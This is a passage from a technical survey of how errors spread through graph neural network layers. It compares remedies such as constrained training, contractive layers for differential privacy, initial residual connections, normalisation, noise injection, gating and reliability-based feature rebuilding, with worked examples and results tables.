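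Their experiments still favour the method. In one task, a network had to find the node where a signal started spreading. In the other, agents had to move together while communicating only with nearby agents, and the training sampled 1,000 eigenvalues between −0.75 and 1.25. The constrained networks lost little accuracy on clean data and degraded much more slowly than unconstrained ones under Gaussian and adversarial noise. Under adversarial noise, they performed nearly as well as networks trained against it, although they had seen none in training.

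Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021), in *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, constrain the loss directly. They randomly alter the graph during training and require that the loss rise by no more than 0.05 on average under changes of size up to 0.2. The weight on the altered graphs increases while the network exceeds this limit and decreases once the network meets it. They tested the method on 100,000 film ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives the root-mean-square error of two-layer networks.

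| Size of the change to the graph | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.832 |
| 0.2 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

The constraint did not measurably worsen results on the intact graph, where they varied by more than 0.1 between data splits. It mattered more in deeper networks. At a change of 0.5, ordinary training gave an error of 1.02 with one layer and twice that with two. However, the constrained network had trained on the same kind of change, so the test does not show how it would handle a different kind of fault.

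### Contraction

When the growth factor $c$ stays below 1, the total error cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ at any depth. *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this property for differential privacy, which guarantees that an output barely depends on any single record, such as one edge of the graph. The usual method adds random noise after every aggregation. Standard accounting adds up the privacy loss from each layer, so deeper networks need more noise.

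Zheng and colleagues keep the intermediate features secret and make every layer a contraction. The trace that one edge leaves in an early layer then shrinks on its way to the output, as an early error would. With $K$ layers and a growth factor of $c$, the noise variance needed is proportional to

$$\min\left(K,\ \frac{1-c^K}{1+c^K}\cdot\frac{1+c}{1-c}\right)$$

For $c = 0.8$, this never exceeds 9. It is 7.3 at 10 layers and 8.8 at 20, where the method therefore needs 44% of the usual variance.

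Their layer mixes the neighbours' average with the average of all nodes, multiplies the result by $c$, and adds a share of the input features. They compared it with GAP, an earlier private network without contraction. In the chain datasets, only the first node of each chain has informative features, so a message must cross the chain before the last node can be classified. The table gives accuracy in per cent, under strong privacy (a budget of 1) and without noise.

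| Dataset | GAP, private | Contractive, private | GAP, no noise | Contractive, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains | 65.6 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Long chains | 61.7 | 70.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Longest chains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cora | 77.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 89.3 |

Contraction helps on short chains, but the advantage disappears on the longest ones, where the signal passes through the most layers that shrink it. The chain results are also imprecise. Zheng and colleagues report the best of three runs, and every score on the shortest chains is a multiple of 1/32, so the 19-point gap may come from as few as six nodes.

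Under weak privacy, a larger growth factor $c$ raised accuracy because the features travelled further, but under strong privacy it reduced accuracy because more of the accumulated noise survived. On chains of eight nodes, the best depth was six or seven layers.

### Returning to the input

A restart, or initial residual connection, mixes the input features $H^{(0)}$ back into every layer:

$$H' = (1-\alpha)\,PH + \alpha H^{(0)}$$

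Here $\alpha$ is the restart weight. APPNP uses this update, and GCNII uses a related one. For the star under the mean rule with self-loops and $\alpha = 0.1$, the table gives the values that an initial error of 1 approaches as layers are added.

| Place | Hub error, no restart | Hub error, restart | Leaf error, no restart | Leaf error, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.385 | 0.433 | 0.154 | 0.142 |
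| The faulty leaf | – | – | 0.154 | 0.298 |
| Each other leaf | 0.385 | 0.354 | 0.154 | 0.116 |

Restarting keeps more of the error at the node where it began. A faulty leaf ends with almost twice the error it would have without the restart, because each layer adds back a tenth of the original error.

The class signal survives for the same reason. Without a restart, all five nodes approach 10, but with one, the leaves that started at 12 and 8 settle at 10.36 and 9.64, so a cut-off at 10 still separates them. A hub error of 1 misclassified the last two leaves after three layers of plain averaging. With the restart, the same error raises them only to 9.99, so they stay on the correct side of the cut-off at every depth. A hub error of 1.1 would still misclassify them.

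Restarts work much better against errors that enter in a later layer. If a hidden feature at the hub is wrong by 1 and the input is correct, the restart doesn't add the error again, and each further layer multiplies it by $0.9P$. The error at every node is 0.13 ten layers later and 0.016 thirty layers later.

The same $\alpha$ may not suit every node. In *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module*, Zhou, Du and colleagues found that features of high-degree nodes become similar to one another faster, and they use a small graph network to set a separate residual strength for each node in each layer. *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) proves that restarts with node-specific strengths keep the Dirichlet energy away from zero and preserve the rank of the features. It also offers a version that needs less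 computation because it sets the strengths from each node's centrality instead of learning them.

*Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the long-run rate at which nodes become alike, relative to the size of their features. It proves that residual connections slow or prevent this collapse for several broad families of random weights. All these proofs concern differences between nodes, whatever their origin, so a faulty leaf that stays distinct from its neighbours also counts as a success.

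### Normalisation

A normalisation layer rescales features to a fixed size or spread. One common form first subtracts each feature's average over the nodes, which removes any error that is equal at every node. It then multiplies the class signal and the remaining error by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

On the star, the centred features are $(0, 2, 2, -2, -2)$, of size 4. Mean aggregation with self-loops halves the leaves' values, and rescaling to size 4 doubles them, so the class signal stays the same at any depth. A hub error of 1 becomes −0.48 at the hub after one layer and 0.29 after two, and it keeps shrinking. Normalisation works well here because the hub's pattern shrinks faster than the class signal.

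An error at a leaf does not fade relative to the class signal, because differences between leaves shrink at exactly the same rate. The error also affects nodes that share no edge with the faulty leaf. If the first leaf reads 16 instead of 12, centring and rescaling the input change the second leaf's value from 2 to 0.72, although its own reading was correct. Rescaling fixes the total spread, and the large value takes up most of it.

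The timing of normalisation also matters. After ten layers of plain averaging, the leaves of the two classes are only 0.004 apart. Restoring the original gap of 4 then means multiplying everything by 1,024, including any small errors from the last few layers. Normalising in every layer keeps the signal large, so a late error of 0.01 stays small relative to it.

This division by the spread can make a cap on the weights ineffective. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) proves that with normalisation the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight norm is at most 1 and the activation is linear. The paper studies ordinary deep networks, not graph networks, but its result means that the product of weight norms is no longer a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant of a graph network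 with normalisation between its layers. In the paper's tests on three image datasets, perturbations that added a new direction to the features reduced accuracy far more than perturbations within the existing directions.

*Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (2024) proves that, in linearised networks, either residual connections or normalization can keep the features from collapsing completely to a single pattern. The theorem does not show whether the patterns that remain are the useful ones.

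### Why damping cannot separate error from signal

A linear network of any depth applies the same operation to an error as to the features. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, in a GCN with the identity in place of ReLU, an input error $E$ leaves the last layer as $P^LEW$, where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices, just as the input $X$ leaves as $P^LXW$. Halving a weight matrix therefore halves both, and a restart, which mixes the input back in, brings back both. Such a network can reduce the error relative to the signal only when the two follow different patterns across nodes or feature columns. This is why averaging removes independent noise under high homophily, where the class signal is smooth across neighbors and the noise is not.

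A nonlinearity does not let the network distinguish an error from a real value when both produce the same input. Suppose the first leaf's observed value is 16. Its true value may be 12 with an error of 4, or 16 with no error. If the network's other inputs are the same in both cases, its output is too, whatever its weights or activation function. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as similar neighbours, a second type of data about the same node, a record of which values are missing, or a trusted copy.

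### Does added noise preserve anything useful?

Chehreghani (2026), in *Persistent Gaussian Perturbations Prevent Oversmoothing in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, prevents smoothing by adding new random noise after every step. The network repeats one update $F$, which shrinks differences between nodes by a factor of at most $c < 1$:

$$H' = F(H) + \sigma\,\Xi$$

$\Xi$ holds independent normal random numbers, and $\sigma$ sets their size. This noise keeps the differences between nodes from vanishing, so the Dirichlet energy settles at a positive level.

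The size of that level needs a correction. Once the process has settled, the average squared size of the differences equals what $F$ leaves of it plus the new noise, $\sigma^2(N-1)d$, for $N$ nodes and $d$ features. $F$ leaves something between nothing and a share $c^2$, so the total lies between

$$\sigma^2(N-1)d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2(N-1)d}{1-c^2}$$

The paper gives the larger number as the lower bound because its proof reverses an inequality. For five nodes with one feature, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, the correct range is 0.04 to 0.21. The main conclusion still holds because 0.04 is positive.

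The preserved differences, however, contain no information about the input. In the first theorem, Chehreghani proves that the differences approach the same probability distribution from every starting point. In the linear experiment, on a random graph of 100 nodes with $c = 0.95$, at most 0.0003% of the initial features' size remained after 250 steps, and the rest of the features was noise.

A second experiment ran a GCN with ReLU repeatedly on Cora's features, with 20 random seeds for each noise level. The settled energy fit $137.86\sigma^2$ almost perfectly. This follows from the update, because scaling the input of a ReLU layer without a bias term scales its output by the same factor. Doubling the noise therefore doubles every settled feature and quadruples the energy.

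The settled noise can still carry information about the graph, because linked nodes receive each other's noise and their values become correlated. With enough feature columns, a classifier could in principle use those correlations to find communities, much as it can in the chaotic phase of random networks. Chehreghani did not measure prediction accuracy and leaves open how it relates to the energy.

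### Using other evidence

A robust average such as the median limits errors through redundancy, so it needs most neighbours to be right. When the first leaf reads 16 instead of 12, the hub's mean rises from 10 to 11, but the median of the four leaves stays at 10. If the leaf read 1,000, the mean would be wrong by 247 and the median would still be correct. But a moderate error can do more harm to the median. If the third leaf reads 12 instead of 8, the mean is off by 1 and the median by 2, because the majority has changed. The leaves gain nothing from a median, as each has only the hub for a neighbour. Redundancy also fails when the neighbours' errors have a common cause.

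**Gating.** A gate gives less weight to neighbours that look suspicious. *ResGCN* (2020), a method for detecting anomalous nodes, models how far each node's data depart from what the rest of the network suggests, and reduces the weight of neighbours with large departures so that anomalies spread less. The drawback is that this can also reduce the weight of nodes whose data are unusual but correct. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) reports a test in which 10% to 40% of the test nodes received random features after training. GTrans, which alters the test graph before prediction, did as well as or better than AirGNN, a network designed to resist abnormal features.

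*Towards Scalable and Deep Graph Neural Networks via Noise Masking* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RMask, a method for removing noise, meaning repeated information rather than wrong values. After two steps on the star, a leaf receives its own value back through the hub, along with the other leaves' values. RMask keeps at each distance only the nodes exactly that many edges away, so a leaf's two-step message contains just the other three leaves. This stops a node's error from returning to it, but the error still reaches the other nodes.

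RMask improved four existing methods on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. On ogbn-arxiv, the accuracy of two methods fell markedly as the number of propagation steps rose to 30, but stayed level or declined only slightly with RMask. These gains support the idea that repeated information worsens over-smoothing, but they are not evidence of resistance to corrupted features.

**Reliability estimates.** *RHEA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes that have both text and images, such as products, without using labels. For each data type, it averages the similarity between a node's features and its neighbours' features, then converts each node's two averages into reliabilities that add up to 1. If the text average is 0.9 and the image average is 0.3, the image gets a reliability of 0.35. RHEA rebuilds any data type that is missing or has a reliability below 0.45, using a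 weighted average of the neighbours that have that type.

Leaving missing neighbours out of the mean avoids a large error. If the first leaf's value is missing and the program stores it as 0, the hub's mean falls from 10 to 7. Averaging only the three observed leaves gives 9.33.

The table shows how well RHEA's groups matched the true classes, averaged over four datasets. The score is normalised mutual information, where 1 is a perfect match.

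| Version | Clean data | Corrupted images | Half the images missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.557 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| No rebuilding | 0.553 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Rebuilding everything | 0.536 | 0.450 | 0.502 |

With corrupted images, rebuilding every feature was no better than rebuilding none, because it replaced good features as well as bad ones. The benefit came from using the reliability score to choose which features to replace. The score rated a random corrupted image as less reliable than a random clean one 96% to 98% of the time.

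RHEA excludes neighbours whose data are missing, but still includes observed neighbours with corrupted data. The features it compares also come from a graph network, so some errors have already spread before the comparison. Because the text and image reliabilities add up to 1, a node whose text and image are equally bad gets 0.5 for each, and RHEA rebuilds neither. RHEA also assumes that neighbours resemble one another, and Zhu and colleagues leave graphs with low homophily to future work. FedMPO uses uncertainty estimates in a similar way across federated clients.

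### Reach and computation

Contraction and restarts both trade reach for stability. A layer with restart $\alpha = 1-c$ multiplies the aggregated features by $c$ and adds a share $1-c$ of the input. In a very deep network of such layers, messages that have travelled at least $k$ steps contribute a share $c^k$ of the final features. If every layer introduces a new error of size $\varepsilon$, these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-c)$.

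| $c$ | Share from 8 or more steps | Share from 20 or more steps | Limit on accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 12% | $10\varepsilon$ |
| 0.8 | 17% | 1.2% | $5\varepsilon$ |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.0001% | $2\varepsilon$ |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the possible error to a fifth and almost eliminates information from eight steps away. Losing that information does little harm on benchmarks where two layers are enough, but serious harm on the chains.

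Most of the remedies need little extra computation. Spectral normalisation adds a few matrix multiplications per weight update and nothing at prediction time, and a restart adds one addition per layer. The training method of Cerviño and colleagues used three altered graphs for each update, so it needs about four passes through the network instead of one. The node-specific strengths of Zhou, Du and colleagues add the computation of another graph layer to every layer, while RHEA has to compare features along every edge for each data type. Normalising over all nodes is awkward when a mini-batch or a federated client holds only part of the graph, because the average and spread then differ from those of the whole graph. RMask reduced total training time because it replaces repeated multiplication by the propagation matrix with short random walks that can run in parallel. For one of the four methods,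 the reduction was by a factor of 2.9 to 4.9.
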